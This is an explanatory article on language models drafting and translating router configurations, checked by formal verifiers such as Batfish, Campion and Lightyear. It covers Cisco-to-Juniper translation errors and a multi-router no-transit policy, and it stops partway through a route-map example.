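# Language models that write router configurations, checked by formal verifiers

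## Router configurations, network verifiers and the drafting loop

A router configuration is the text file that sets a router's addresses, neighbors, routing protocols and filtering rules. Network engineers traditionally write these files by hand, in command languages that differ between router makers, and a mistake in one file can interrupt service for everyone behind the router. Since 2023 researchers have had large language models draft or repair configurations and have passed the drafts to verifiers, programs that check a configuration against a precise statement of what it must achieve, called a specification. When a verifier rejects a draft, it returns a reason, often a specific route or packet that the draft handles wrongly, and the model uses that reason to try again. Much of this work relies on Batfish, an open-source verifier about a decade older than these experiments.

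### What a configuration contains

A router forwards each packet by looking up its destination address in a table. This forwarding is called the data plane. The control plane is the set of protocols that fill in the table. Routers send their neighbors the addresses they can reach, and each router computes its routes from what it receives. Addresses are grouped into blocks called prefixes. The prefix 5.5.5.0/24 covers the 256 addresses that share their first 24 bits with 5.5.5.0, and the longer prefix 5.5.5.128/25 covers half of them.

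The two most important protocols here are OSPF and BGP. OSPF works inside one network. The configuration assigns a cost to each link, and the routers find the path with the lowest total cost to each destination. BGP works between networks, each of which is an autonomous system (AS) with its own number. A BGP router announces to each neighbor the prefixes to which it will carry that neighbor's traffic. The neighbor's policy determines whether it accepts an announcement and which one it prefers when several cover the same prefix. Commercial relationships often determine this preference.

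Engineers write such policies from a few building blocks. A prefix list names a set of prefixes. A community is a label, such as 20:30, that a router attaches to a BGP route and later rules can match. A route map is an ordered list of rules, called stanzas. Each stanza accepts or rejects the routes that meet its conditions and may alter the ones it accepts. An access control list (ACL) is an ordered list of rules that permit or deny packets.

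Here is a small route map in the syntax of the router maker Cisco. It filters routes that arrive from a neighbor.

```
ip prefix-list PRIVATE permit 192.168.0.0/16 le 32
ip prefix-list SHORT permit 0.0.0.0/0 le 24
ip community-list standard CUSTOMER permit 20:30

route-map IMPORT deny 10
 match ip address prefix-list PRIVATE
route-map IMPORT permit 20
 match community CUSTOMER
 set local-preference 300
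route-map IMPORT permit 30
 match ip address prefix-list SHORT
 set local-preference 100
```

The first list covers a block that organizations use only internally and every smaller block inside it ("le 32" means prefixes of up to 32 bits). The second covers any prefix of up to 24 bits. Local preference is a number that ranks routes to the same prefix, and the router chooses the route with the highest number.

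Suppose a route for 5.5.5.0/24 arrives with the community 20:30. Stanza 10 does not match it, because the prefix lies outside the private block. Stanza 20 does match, so the router accepts the route, sets its local preference to 300 and never checks stanza 30, which would also have matched. If stanzas 20 and 30 were swapped, the same route would receive a preference of 100, and the router might send the customer's traffic along a different path. A route for 5.5.5.128/25 without the community matches none of the three stanzas. The router rejects it, because a Cisco route map ends with an unwritten rule that denies everything.

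*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) defines the first-match rule as a function. For a list of rules S₁, …, Sₙ and an input r (a route or a packet), M(r) is the rule Sₖ with the smallest k that r matches. The implicit denial is one more rule at the end of the list. The definition leaves out jumps to other route maps, which real route maps can contain. Other makers' routers work in much the same way. According to Nokia's *Routing policies*, a router processes a policy's statements in order, a route must meet all of a statement's conditions to match it, and the engineer can set the default action for routes that match no statement.

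ACLs follow the first-match rule as well. In one example from Batfish's *Access-lists and firewall rules*, line 460 of an ACL denies domain-name lookups from 10.10.10.42 to a server, and line 660 permits them from the whole block 10.10.10.0/24. The ACL therefore blocks a lookup from 10.10.10.42 but permits one from 10.10.10.1. If the two lines were swapped, the denial would never take effect.

### Why one wrong line can cut off a network

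*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the original Batfish paper by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, cites a misconfiguration that disrupted service for all of Time Warner's customers for over an hour. Errors of this kind are obvious immediately, but others stay hidden for months.

Fogel and colleagues give a simplified example from the configurations of a large university network. A customer owns two prefixes, 2.2.2.0/24 and 3.3.3.0/24, and connects to the network through two routers, n1 and n2. Each router has a prefix list of the customer routes it will accept, and the list on n2 omits 3.3.3.0/24. Nothing seems wrong at first, because traffic for 3.3.3.0/24 goes through n1. When n1 or its link to the customer fails, n2 should take over, but it has been discarding the customer's announcement of 3.3.3.0/24. That prefix becomes unreachable because of an error in a list that nobody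 has changed recently.

### How Batfish checks a configuration

Batfish can find such an error before anyone installs the file. It needs only the raw configuration files, as Halperin (2019), one of its developers, explained in a talk. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes four stages.

1. Batfish parses the text and translates it into a model that is independent of the router maker. What one maker calls a route map and another a policy statement becomes the same kind of object. In the original version, an OSPF cost of 500 on interface I of router N became the logical fact OspfCost(N, I, 500); the current version uses Java data structures.
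2. It computes the data plane. For this it needs an environment: which links are up, and which routes outside neighbors announce. The simulated routers exchange routes, round after round, until nothing changes. The result is a forwarding table for every router.
3. It checks a property of the data plane, for instance that web traffic from A can reach B. Either the property holds or Batfish returns a counterexample, which is a packet header and a starting point.
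4. It traces the counterexample through the network and lists the routes and ACL lines that the packet meets on the way.

The original version could take hours, which would be too slow for a loop that repeats the check after every correction. Brown and colleagues rewrote most of it. On a laptop, the newer version loads a data-center network of 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes, computes its data plane and answers 100 reachability queries within five minutes.

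Some queries skip the simulation and examine a single policy. Three of them recur in the experiments with language models:

- `searchRoutePolicies` takes a route map, a set of routes and an action, and looks for a route in the set on which the map performs that action.
- `compareRoutePolicies` takes two versions of a route map and looks for routes that they treat differently.
- `searchFilters` does for ACLs and packets what the first query does for route maps. For the ACL above, a search for denied lookups from 10.10.10.0/24 returns a packet from 10.10.10.42 and identifies line 460 as the cause.

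A search gives much more assurance than a test. Batfish's *Analyzing BGP Route Policies* shows this with two border routers that should reject every private prefix a customer announces. Both routers correctly rejected one such prefix, 10.0.0.0/24, in a test. A search over all private prefixes then found that the second router accepted a route for 192.168.0.0/32. One line of its prefix list lacked "ge 16", so the line covered the /16 block itself but none of the smaller blocks inside it. The same router had a community list with 2:30 in place of 20:30, and another search found a customer route that the router would fail to pass on to its provider.

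When a search returns nothing, no such route exists, provided that the query supports every feature in the policy. According to Batfish's *Routing Protocol Sessions and Policies*, `searchRoutePolicies` can return nothing because the policy uses an unsupported feature, even when the policy does misbehave. The tool logs a warning in that case.

### Simulation, symbolic reasoning and emulation

Batfish computes routes by simulating one environment at a time. To see what happens when a link fails, an engineer must run the simulation again with that link down, and a network with many links has many possible combinations of failures.

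Symbolic reasoning covers many cases at once by describing them with a logical formula. Once the forwarding tables exist, Batfish represents a set of packets as a formula over the bits of the packet header, so one computation covers every possible packet. The route-map searches treat routes in a similar way. However, the environment, including link failures and outside announcements, stays fixed. In *A General Framework for Compositional Network Modeling*, Mahajan contrasts this with Minesweeper, a verifier that expresses the routing itself as constraints and gives them to a general-purpose solver. Minesweeper can treat link failures and outside announcements as unknowns, and the solver looks for a combination that breaks the property. This approach is usually slower. Brown and colleagues found a general solver too slow for checking the data planes of large networks and replaced it with a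 custom engine in 2018.

In emulation, engineers run the real router software on virtual machines or containers and observe what it does, instead of relying on a model of the router. This answers questions that the manuals leave open, such as what happens to incoming routes when a configuration refers to an undefined route map. But emulation, like simulation, shows only one environment at a time, and it is harder to scale to the size of a real network. Brown and colleagues use small emulated networks mainly to check that Batfish's model agrees with real routers.

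### The drafting loop

Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, put a language model and a set of verifiers into a loop, with a person outside it. In outline:

```
draft = model(task description)
repeat up to N times:
    errors = syntax_check(draft)
    if there are no errors:
        errors = semantic_check(draft, specification)
    if there are no errors:
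        return draft as accepted
    draft = model(draft, errors in plain language)
hand the draft and the errors to a person
```

The syntax check comes first because a line that the verifier cannot parse may hide an error in behavior. It runs again after every correction because GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Mondal and colleagues used, sometimes fixed a semantic error but introduced a new syntax error in the same edit. A short script turns the verifier's terse output into a sentence for the model, for example that a certain route map permits routes with the community 100:1 when it should deny them.

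The semantic check depends on the task. For a translation between two vendors' configuration languages, it can be Campion, which reports differences between two configurations. For a policy that spans several routers, it can be a set of Batfish searches that each check one router, an approach modeled on the verifier Lightyear. The limit N also matters because a model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

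### What acceptance is relative to

Let C be the configurations, e an environment and φ the specification, and let M(C, e) be the data plane that the verifier's model of the routers predicts. When a verifier accepts C, it has shown that M(C, e) satisfies φ for every environment e it checked. Acceptance therefore depends on the specification, the model and the environments checked.

Specifications for whole networks are usually lists of simple statements. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) uses four types: traffic from router r can reach prefix p, traffic from r cannot reach p, traffic from r to p always passes through router w, and traffic from r to p spreads over n paths. Such lists are rarely complete, and Mondal and colleagues note that in practice some configurations satisfy the specification but are still unacceptable to the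 user. Even one plain English requirement can have several meanings. Brown and colleagues count four readings of the requirement that hosts in group A should reach hosts in group B, depending on whether "all" or "some" applies to each group. A specification can also be too strict. A check that host A can reach service B may fail only because the network correctly drops packets with forged source addresses.

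The model of the routers also has gaps, and Protogeros and colleagues name limited protocol coverage and inaccurate modelling as reasons operators have been slow to adopt verifiers. The result of a check depends on the environment too. For example, a reachability check accepts the configuration with the faulty prefix list on n2 when every link is up, but rejects it when n1 is down.

### The position in 2022

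A year before the first of these experiments, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2022), two researchers at Huawei, surveyed what language models had achieved for programming and asked how much of it would carry over to networks. In *Neural language models for network configuration*, they knew of no one who had yet used such models to verify or write configurations. They called writing configurations a "moonshot", for two main reasons.

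One obstacle was the shortage of training data. OpenAI had trained its programming model Codex on 179 gigabytes of Python files from the public web, but network operators keep their configurations private. The largest collection that Ben Houidi and Rossi found in the research literature had 240,000 lines from three autonomous systems. Much of that text consists of addresses and other identifiers that have meaning only inside one network, which makes it harder to learn from.

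The other was reliability. A model that gets 99.99% of lines right still makes 10 errors in 100,000 lines, and Ben Houidi and Rossi thought that no rational operator would use its output as is. At that rate, the data center that Brown and colleagues measured, with about 8.7 million lines of configuration, would have some 865 faulty lines. Ben Houidi and Rossi did not expect manual review to solve the problem, since people may find a machine's mistakes harder to spot than their own. They concluded that serious work on the subject would first require extremely reliable verification.

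The worry about data faded quickly. By 2023 GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no special training on configurations, could produce promising drafts from a description of the task. Reliability remained a worry, because Mondal and colleagues found that GPT-4, without a verifier, made elementary errors that would get a human operator fired.

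## Translating a Cisco configuration into Juniper syntax

When an organization replaces a Cisco router with a Juniper one, engineers have to rewrite the configuration in Juniper's language so that the new router behaves the same way. In the first of their two experiments, in February and March 2023, Mondal and colleagues gave this task to GPT-4.

Translation suits the drafting loop because the original file serves as the specification, so nobody has to write down what each route map should do. The new file is correct if it treats every route and packet as the old file did. But a faithful translation also copies the original's mistakes. The route maps in the experiment have the same names as those in Batfish's tutorial network, where one router's filter for private addresses lacks "ge 16". An exact translation of that filter would pass the check and still let private routes in.

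The Cisco file came from Batfish's examples. It was short enough for GPT-4's input limit but used BGP, OSPF, prefix lists and route maps. Mondal and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask GPT-4 for an equivalent Juniper configuration. They checked only routing and forwarding and ignored other features, such as time server settings.

The drafting loop is called Verified Prompt Programming, and CoSynth is a design for a system that would run it. A script called the humanizer turns the verifiers' output into prompts. Each chat opens with standing instructions that warn against common mistakes. For larger networks, another module splits the task by router.

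Mondal and colleagues did not build CoSynth. They had no access to GPT-4's programming interface (API), so they pasted every prompt into ChatGPT by hand.

### How Campion compares two configurations

Batfish checked the syntax of each draft, and Campion checked its behavior. Tang, Kakarla and colleagues (2021) designed Campion for engineers who translate configurations themselves or who keep two routers of different makes as backups for each other.

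Campion starts from Batfish's vendor-independent model of both files and pairs up the corresponding parts, such as the route maps that apply to the same BGP neighbor. It compares simple settings, such as OSPF costs, value by value. Route maps and ACLs need a different method, because two of them can be written differently and still behave the same way.

For a route map, Campion groups all possible routes by the stanza that decides them. Let Rₖ be the set of routes that stanza k of the Cisco map decides, and aₖ the action it takes on them. Let R′ⱼ and a′ⱼ be the same for stanza j of the Juniper map. Campion compares each Cisco stanza with each Juniper stanza. If some route lies in both Rₖ and R′ⱼ, and aₖ differs from a′ⱼ, the two maps treat that route differently. Campion reports all the affected prefixes, the two actions and the lines responsible.

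A single counterexample would be less useful than Campion's reports. Campion found two unrelated differences between two route maps from a university network, while the verifier Minesweeper returned one route that illustrated one of them. When Tang and colleagues made Minesweeper search repeatedly for new counterexamples, it took seven counterexamples to cover all the prefix ranges involved in that difference. Campion's reports are complete only for prefixes, and for communities they give one example.

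Tang and colleagues also proved that if all corresponding parts are equivalent, the two configurations produce the same routes, so Campion does not need to simulate BGP or OSPF. This guarantee applies only if Campion supports every routing feature the configurations use. Campion can also raise false alarms, because two parts can differ without affecting the network. For example, the university's Cisco router had no command to pass communities on to some BGP neighbors, whereas Juniper routers pass them on by default. This difference had no effect because the university's core routers did not attach any communities.

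People make the same kinds of mistakes when they translate configurations. A cloud provider's operators ran Campion on about 30 planned router replacements whose configurations they had translated by hand. It found one wrong community and three wrong local preferences, one of which would have caused a severe outage. The files were thousands of lines long, so the operators' error rate was far lower than that of GPT-4, which made eight kinds of error in one short file.

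### Turning reports into prompts

The humanizer is a Python script with a fixed sentence pattern for each class of error. It fills in the names and values that Batfish or Campion reports. Mondal and colleagues distinguish four classes:

- **Syntax error.** A line is not valid Juniper syntax. The prompt quotes the line and states that it contains a syntax error.
- **Structural mismatch.** One file has a component that the other lacks. For example, the prompt points out that the original applies an import route map to BGP neighbor 2.3.4.5 and that the translation has no such map.
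- **Attribute difference.** A number differs between the files. For example, the prompt gives the OSPF cost of a certain interface as 1 in the original and 0 in the translation.
- **Policy behavior difference.** A route map or ACL treats some input differently. For example, the prompt explains that the policy `to_provider` accepts the prefix 1.2.3.0/25 in the original but rejects it in the translation.

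Mondal and colleagues handle syntax errors and structural mismatches early because both can hide attribute and policy differences. Policy differences were the hardest to describe, since the set of affected routes can be complicated. They gave only one concrete example per prompt, which leaves out much of the detail in Campion's report.

Eight kinds of error appeared at some point during the translation. The automatic prompts were enough to fix six of them.

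| Error in the translation | What the setting does | Class | Fixed by automatic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing local AS number | Gives the AS number that the router presents to a BGP neighbor | Syntax | Yes |
| Invalid prefix-list syntax | Names a set of prefixes | Syntax | Yes |
| Missing or extra BGP policy | Filters routes to or from a neighbor | Structural | Yes |
| Different OSPF link cost | Influences which path is shortest | Attribute | Yes |
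| Different OSPF passive setting | Controls whether the router forms OSPF connections on an interface | Attribute | Yes |
| Wrong MED value | Tells a neighboring network which of several links to prefer | Policy | Yes |
| Different prefix lengths matched | Determines which smaller blocks a rule covers | Policy | No |
| Different redistribution into BGP | Determines which routes from other protocols BGP announces | Policy | No |

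GPT-4 fixed every error for which the prompt identified an invalid line, a missing component or a wrong number. The two errors it didn't fix were policy errors, for which the prompt gave an example of wrong behavior and GPT-4 had to work out the cause.

### The missing "ge 24"

The original file contained this line, shown here without its sequence number:

```
ip prefix-list our-networks permit 1.2.3.0/24 ge 24
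```

The suffix "ge 24" means "with a prefix length of 24 bits or more". The line therefore matches 1.2.3.0/24 and every smaller block inside it, down to single addresses. There is one /24, two /25s, four /26s and so on up to 256 /32s, for a total of 511 prefixes.

GPT-4 usually left out the suffix. Without it, a Juniper prefix list that contains only 1.2.3.0/24 matches that prefix but none of the 510 longer prefixes within it. In the sample prompt's example of this error, the original router would announce 1.2.3.0/25 to its provider, but the translated one would not.

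When prompted to correct the error, GPT-4 sometimes wrote a range into the list:

```
prefix-list our-networks { 1.2.3.0/24-32; }
```

This looks reasonable but is not valid. According to Juniper's *Example*, a guide to prefix lists with a worked configuration, a list cannot contain a range, and a route must match one of its entries exactly. The range belongs in the policy that refers to the list:

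```
prefix-list our-networks {
    1.2.3.0/24;
}
policy-statement to_provider {
    term own-networks {
        from {
            prefix-list-filter our-networks orlonger;
        }
        then accept;
    }
}
```

The keyword `orlonger` extends the match to all smaller blocks inside a listed block. In Juniper's example, the list contains 172.16.3.64/28. When an engineer adds a route for 172.16.3.65/32, which is inside that block but not in the list, the router announces it too. Another valid translation drops the list and puts `route-filter 1.2.3.0/24 orlonger` directly in the policy.

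A line-by-line translation cannot produce the first solution, because one Cisco line becomes two pieces of Juniper configuration in different places. In an earlier version of the paper, Mondal and colleagues report that GPT-4 eventually found a correct translation after they told it about the error. They still count the error as one of the two that the automatic prompts did not fix.

Experienced engineers have made the same mistake. In the university network that Tang and colleagues examined, a Cisco router's list covered two /16 blocks and everything inside them, while the list on its Juniper backup covered only the blocks themselves. The difference had been there for nearly three years. The operators agreed that it was an error but were not sure which router was right. Campion cannot determine this because it only compares the two files. A translation experiment avoids the problem by treating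 the original as correct.

### Redistribution into BGP

A router can use BGP to announce routes it learned from another protocol, such as OSPF. This is called redistribution. A Cisco configuration sets a separate route map for it, while a Juniper configuration typically uses the same policy that controls which BGP routes the router exports. If a rule in that Juniper policy accepts routes by prefix alone, it also accepts matching routes from OSPF.

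GPT-4's translation had this problem, and Campion detected that the Juniper version redistributed routes that the Cisco version did not. The fix was to add the condition "from bgp" in several places in the policy so that the rules would apply only to BGP routes. Juniper's guide uses a similar condition, "from protocol static", to announce only static routes, which an engineer enters by hand.

The automatic prompt gave an example of the wrong behavior, but GPT-4 did not infer this solution from it and usually left the configuration unchanged. GPT-4 fixed the problem when Mondal and colleagues told it directly to add "from bgp" conditions. In the CoSynth design, an expert who has seen the error once could add this hint to the standing instructions so that later translations start with it.

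### Leverage

GPT-4 sometimes introduced a new error while fixing another, and sometimes brought back an error it had already fixed. Mondal and colleagues eventually reached a translation in which neither Batfish nor Campion found any errors.

To measure how much work the verifiers saved, they define leverage as the number of automatic prompts divided by the number of human prompts. One run took 20 automatic prompts and 2 human prompts:

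L = 20 / 2 = 10

Some of the 20 prompts corrected syntax errors that GPT-4 had introduced while fixing errors in behavior.

This figure is weak evidence of saved labor. It comes from one run on one file, and Mondal and colleagues note that leverage can vary between runs because the model's output is partly random. There were so few human prompts that one more would have reduced the leverage to 6.7 and one fewer would have raised it to 20. The researchers do not report how many runs they made, how often the first draft failed or how often the loop ended without a correct translation. They also pasted in the "automatic" prompts themselves, so the experiment did not measure how much time a working system would save.

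The definition of leverage assumes that a person would otherwise have had to write every automatic prompt, but a person might fix several errors with one prompt or edit the file directly. Leverage also rises when a model needs more automatic corrections. A better model that needed only 4 automatic prompts and the same 2 human prompts would have a leverage of 2, even though the person would do no more work than before and the translation would be finished sooner. Mondal and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version of their paper that leverage would fall if a future model produced nearly perfect configurations. They argued that a verifier would be worth having even at a leverage of 1, because router configurations have to be correct.

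That argument is stronger than the number. The experiment shows that the loop could correct one faulty draft, with little human advice, until Campion accepted it. For the supported features, acceptance means that the two files are equivalent, however many prompts it took.

### When the checker is also a language model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2025) later built a system, described in *INTA*, that translates Nokia router configurations into Huawei ones and checks the result with a language model instead of a formal comparison.

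INTA splits the original file into fragments, and the model describes the purpose of each one. The system uses these descriptions to find the relevant parts of Huawei's manuals, which run to about 22,000 pages. The model then translates the fragments one by one. A conventional program built from the manuals checks the syntax. To check behavior, the model compares the original with the translation, marks each fragment as consistent or inconsistent, and adds a comment. It then revises the inconsistent fragments using the manuals. INTA keeps a revision only if it does not increase the number of syntax errors. Finally, the model compares the files again and writes a report for the engineer.

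Wei and colleagues tested INTA on 1,063 lines from 53 files, of which 16 were real configurations from industry. With DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, INTA produced the largest shares of valid commands and of reference commands. With OpenAI's GPT-4o it produced slightly more lines identical to the reference, 65.31%. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3:

| Measure | Model alone | INTA |
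|---|---|---|
| Commands with valid syntax in a valid place in the file | 73.15% | 98.15% |
| Commands from a reference translation that appear in the output | 69.44% | 84.72% |
| Full lines identical to the reference translation | 59.59% | 64.64% |

None of these figures measures equivalence, because a valid command can do the wrong thing and a correct translation can differ from the reference. Having the model check and revise its own work raised the share of reference commands by only about two percentage points.

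Human experts then examined 12 of INTA's reports for each of three models. The reports caught every incorrect fragment, of which there were 9 or 10 per model. They also flagged 6 to 10 correct fragments, mostly because the models marked differences in wording that did not affect behavior. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. A checker that misses 25% of errors would still catch 10 out of 10 about 6% of the time.

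Wei and colleagues acknowledge that INTA cannot guarantee equivalence and leave formal verification to future work. Campion examines every possible route through a pair of route maps, whereas a language model compares the meaning of the two texts. INTA also uses the same model to translate and to check, so if the model wrongly treats a Juniper prefix list as covering smaller blocks, it may leave out `orlonger` and then approve the result.

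INTA's method has broader coverage than Campion, which works only with configuration languages that Batfish can parse. Wei and colleagues consider Batfish's language support limited and laborious to extend. They estimate that adding a new router maker to INTA takes about 100 lines of code and two days of work.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, at least on simple tasks, but AI judges still often disagree about the results. In *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation*, Menezes, Bitzki and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, turn structured descriptions into commands for Cisco, Arista and Huawei devices. Three smaller language models voted on each result. They judged 98.2% of 667 valid runs correct but disagreed with one another on 225 of them. In 17 other runs, one judge failed because of a login error, which the system at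 first recorded as a translation fault.

Menezes and colleagues list the use of language models instead of formal verifiers as a threat to the validity of their results. Their tasks covered only basic port and interface settings, not routing policies, the area where GPT-4 had needed human help in 2023.

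## Writing a no-transit policy for several routers

Unlike a translation, a new policy needs someone to write a specification. In their second experiment, Mondal and colleagues had GPT-4 configure a whole network to follow a common policy called no-transit. Under this policy, an organization that buys Internet access from several providers exchanges traffic with each of them but does not carry traffic from one provider to another over its own links.

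BGP makes it easy to offer transit by accident. If the organization's routers pass an announcement from one provider on to a second, the second provider learns a path through the organization and may send traffic along it. The policy therefore mainly has to stop the routers from announcing one provider's routes to another.

The test network was a star with router R1 at the center. R1 connected to the customer, and each outer router connected R1 to a different provider. The customer and each provider had to be able to reach each other, but no provider could be allowed to reach another. Mondal and colleagues wrote that the network had six routers in the published paper, but seven in the earlier version. Both versions name R2 to R6 as R1's neighbors, which makes six routers including R1.

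### The global prompt

Mondal and colleagues first described the whole policy to GPT-4 at once, and it produced two strategies. One filtered routes by AS path, the list of autonomous systems that an announcement has passed through. The other stopped R1 from announcing the providers' prefixes to other routers. Either can work in principle, but the second needs a complete list of those prefixes.

GPT-4 got neither one right. After correcting the syntax and the connections between routers, Mondal and colleagues gave it counterexample packets, the kind of feedback a whole-network verifier such as Minesweeper provides. GPT-4 then switched back and forth between incorrect strategies.

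A counterexample packet shows that something is wrong but gives little indication of where. Suppose a packet can travel from R2's provider to R3's because a route announcement traveled the other way. The announcement passed through the import and export policies of R3, then R1, then R2, and a filter in any of these six policies would have stopped it. The right place for the filter depends on the strategy, and the packet doesn't help in choosing one.

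Mondal and colleagues attribute the failure to the many solutions that a global specification allows. They had better results with a separate policy for each router, because they could then trace each error to one route map. They do not report how many attempts they made with either kind of prompt, so the comparison is an informal observation.

### Why local rules are enough

The local policies follow the method of Lightyear, a verifier that Tang, Beckett and colleagues designed for networks too large to analyze as a whole (*LIGHTYEAR*, 2022). Four of the seven researchers also worked on the GPT-4 experiment.

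Their example has three routers, here called A, B and C. A connects to the provider ISP1, B to the provider ISP2, and C to a customer. No route from ISP1 may reach ISP2. Three local facts guarantee this:

1. A's import policy adds the community 100:1 to every route from ISP1.
2. B's export policy to ISP2 rejects every route that carries 100:1.
3. No other policy in the network removes 100:1 from a route.

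Suppose that a route from ISP1 reached ISP2. It entered through A, so it carried the community 100:1 (fact 1). It still carried the community when it arrived at B's export policy (fact 3), which must have rejected it (fact 2). This is a contradiction, so no such route exists. The argument does not depend on the path between A and B or on what the outside networks announce, so it holds for every announcement and every combination of failed links.

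An engineer writing the local checks by hand could easily forget fact 3, and then every check could pass while the network leaked routes. Lightyear avoids this by generating the checks itself. The user gives each location an invariant, a condition that every route there must meet. A location is a router or one direction of a connection between two routers.

The invariants need a way to express that a route came from ISP1. For this the user defines a "ghost attribute", FromISP1, which exists only in the proof. It becomes true when A imports a route from ISP1 and is false for routes that enter the network elsewhere. If Comm(r) is the set of communities on route r, the invariants are:

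| Location | Invariant |
|---|---|
| Connections from outside neighbors | None (any route may arrive) |
| Connection from B to ISP2 | FromISP1(r) is false |
| Everywhere else | If FromISP1(r) is true, then 100:1 ∈ Comm(r) |

Let I(X) be the set of routes that meet the invariant at router X, and I(X→Y) the set for the connection from X to Y. For each connection, Lightyear checks that:

- X's export policy turns every route in I(X) into a route in I(X→Y) or rejects it.
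- Y's import policy turns every route in I(X→Y) into a route in I(Y) or rejects it.
- Every route that X itself originates and sends to Y is in I(X→Y).

Each check assumes that the invariant holds at one location and proves that it holds at the next. Lightyear also checks that the invariant at the location of interest implies the global policy. Tang and colleagues proved that if all the checks pass, the policy holds for all outside announcements and all router and link failures.

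Each check concerns a single policy on a single router, so the number of checks grows only in proportion to the size of the network. A failed check identifies the faulty policy and gives an example of a route that the policy handles incorrectly. This is more useful to a language model than a counterexample packet that crosses the whole network. A large cloud provider ran Lightyear for six months on a network with hundreds of routers and found real bugs. The main drawback is that someone has to write the invariants.

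A network that rejects every route satisfies no-transit, so the task also requires that the customer stay reachable. To prove this, the user gives Lightyear a path, such as from the customer through C and B to ISP2, and Lightyear checks that every policy along it lets the customer's routes through. In the example, C must not accept a customer route with 100:1 still attached, since B would later reject it. A router passes on only its best route to each prefix, so a competing route to the customer's prefix must not carry 100:1 either. This guarantee is weaker than the one for no-transit because it applies only if the customer announces its prefix and every link on the chosen path is up.

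### One prompt per router

In the star network, Mondal and colleagues used a new prompt for each router. The prompt for R1 contained the policy, which required R1 to add a different community to the routes from each outer router, and to reject routes with the other routers' communities before announcing anything to a provider's router. In the earlier version of the paper, the communities run from 100:1 for R2 to 104:1 for R6.

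R1 thus does both the tagging and the filtering. No other router lies between the two steps, so fact 3 concerns only R1's own policies. This makes the task easier than writing a policy that several routers must carry out together.

Batfish checked each route map with `searchRoutePolicies`, which covers all possible routes. To check the global policy, Mondal and colleagues used Batfish to simulate BGP across the whole network. They did not prove that the local policies implied the global one, although they note that Lightyear's technique could do this.

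The simulation can reveal problems that a search of one route map cannot, such as a correct map that R1 applies to the wrong neighbor. But it covers only the announcements and links in the simulated environment. If the customer announced its prefix over BGP with the community 100:1 already attached, R1's export policies would reject the route on its way to R3, R4, R5 and R6, and four of the five providers would not learn it. The searches would find no error, because R1's route maps would be doing what the prompt specified. The simulation would also miss the problem unless it included such an announcement. Lightyear's check of the customer's path, however, would fail until R1 was configured to remove the community.

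### The topology checker

GPT-4 sometimes gave a router the wrong address or left out its neighbors, and either mistake makes a correct policy useless. Mondal and colleagues therefore wrote a third checker, a Python program that compares each configuration with the intended topology (the routers and the connections between them).

They did not write the description of the topology by hand, since that is also prone to error. A script took the number of routers and produced two versions of the same star network. One was an English text for GPT-4, and the other was a structured file in the JSON format for the checker. The checker read the interfaces, BGP neighbors and announced networks from GPT-4's configuration and reported every difference from the file. Its messages covered:

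- **Addresses.** An interface had the address 2.0.0.2 when it should have had 2.0.0.1.
- **AS numbers.** The router gave its own AS number as 3 when it should have been 1.
- **Neighbors.** The configuration lacked the neighbor 1.0.0.1 in AS 1, or included a neighbor that did not exist.
- **Networks.** The router failed to announce a network, or announced 7.0.0.0/24 although R1 had no direct connection to it.

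The earlier version of the paper also lists a wrong router ID, the number by which a router identifies itself to others.

These messages include the expected value and often the value found, so GPT-4 has little to work out. The checker also catches errors that the other two checks miss. A configuration with a missing neighbor can have perfect syntax and correct route maps. It even satisfies no-transit for that neighbor's provider, because the router and the neighbor exchange no routes.

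### Standing instructions

Mondal and colleagues gave GPT-4 four standing instructions, each against a mistake that it kept repeating.

The researchers told GPT-4 to write a configuration file, because it often produced commands for an engineer to type at the router instead. They also banned keywords such as `exit`, `write` and `configure terminal`, which GPT-4 tended to put in the wrong places. When a file needed extra setup commands, the researchers added them before running Batfish.

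A third instruction covered how to match communities. GPT-4 sometimes wrote `match community 100:1`, but a Cisco route map cannot match a community value directly. The configuration must first define a community list containing the value, which the route map then refers to.

The fourth dealt with a more dangerous mistake, because the faulty version is valid syntax. To add a community, GPT-4 tended to write:

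```
route-map FROM-R2 permit 10
 set community 100:1
```

According to *BGP Essentials* (2008), a guide on a networking blog, this command replaces all the communities already on the route with the new one. To keep them, the line must end with the keyword `additive`, an option that Cisco documents. GPT-4 left it out even when the prompt asked it to "add" a community.

In the three-router example, this mistake could break the no-transit policy. If B added a community to incoming routes for some other purpose and left out `additive`, it would erase 100:1, and its export policy would then let ISP1's routes through to ISP2. In the star network, R1 would still add the community that it later filters on, so no route would leak between providers, but R1 would erase communities set by other networks. A search for routes that leave the import policy without 100:1 would find none, so to catch the error,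 the specification would also have to require the import policy to keep existing communities.

With the standing instructions and Batfish's syntax messages, GPT-4 got rid of the common syntax errors. Two problems still needed human help. In one, GPT-4 attached a route map to a neighbor outside the `router bgp` block, although such commands belong inside it. Batfish flagged the line, but its message did not give GPT-4 enough information to move it. The other problem was a logic error.

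### "And" or "or"

R1's export policy toward R2 had to reject any route that came from R3, R4, R5 or R6. GPT-4 produced a route map like this one, shown here with more descriptive names:

```
ip community-list standard FROM-R3 permit 101:1
ip community-list standard FROM-R4 permit 102:1
ip community-list standard FROM-R5 permit 103:1
ip community-list standard FROM-R6 permit 104:1

route-map TO-R2 deny 10
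 match community FROM-R3
 match community FROM-R4
 match community FROM-R5
 match community FROM-R6
route-map TO-R2 permit 20
```

Mondal and colleagues read the four conditions in stanza 10 as joined by "and", so that a route must carry all four communities to match. On that reading, a route from R3's provider leaks as follows:

1. The provider announces 5.5.5.0/24 to R3, which passes the route on to R1.
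2. R1's import policy adds 101:1.
3. R1 applies `TO-R2`. The route meets the first condition of stanza 10 but lacks 102:1, 103:1 and 104:1, so the stanza does not match.
4. Stanza 20 has no conditions. As Cisco explains in its guide to route maps, such a stanza matches every route that reaches it, so R1 permits the route.
5. R1 announces the route to R2, which announces it to its own provider. That provider can now send traffic for 5.5.5.0/24 through the organization's network.

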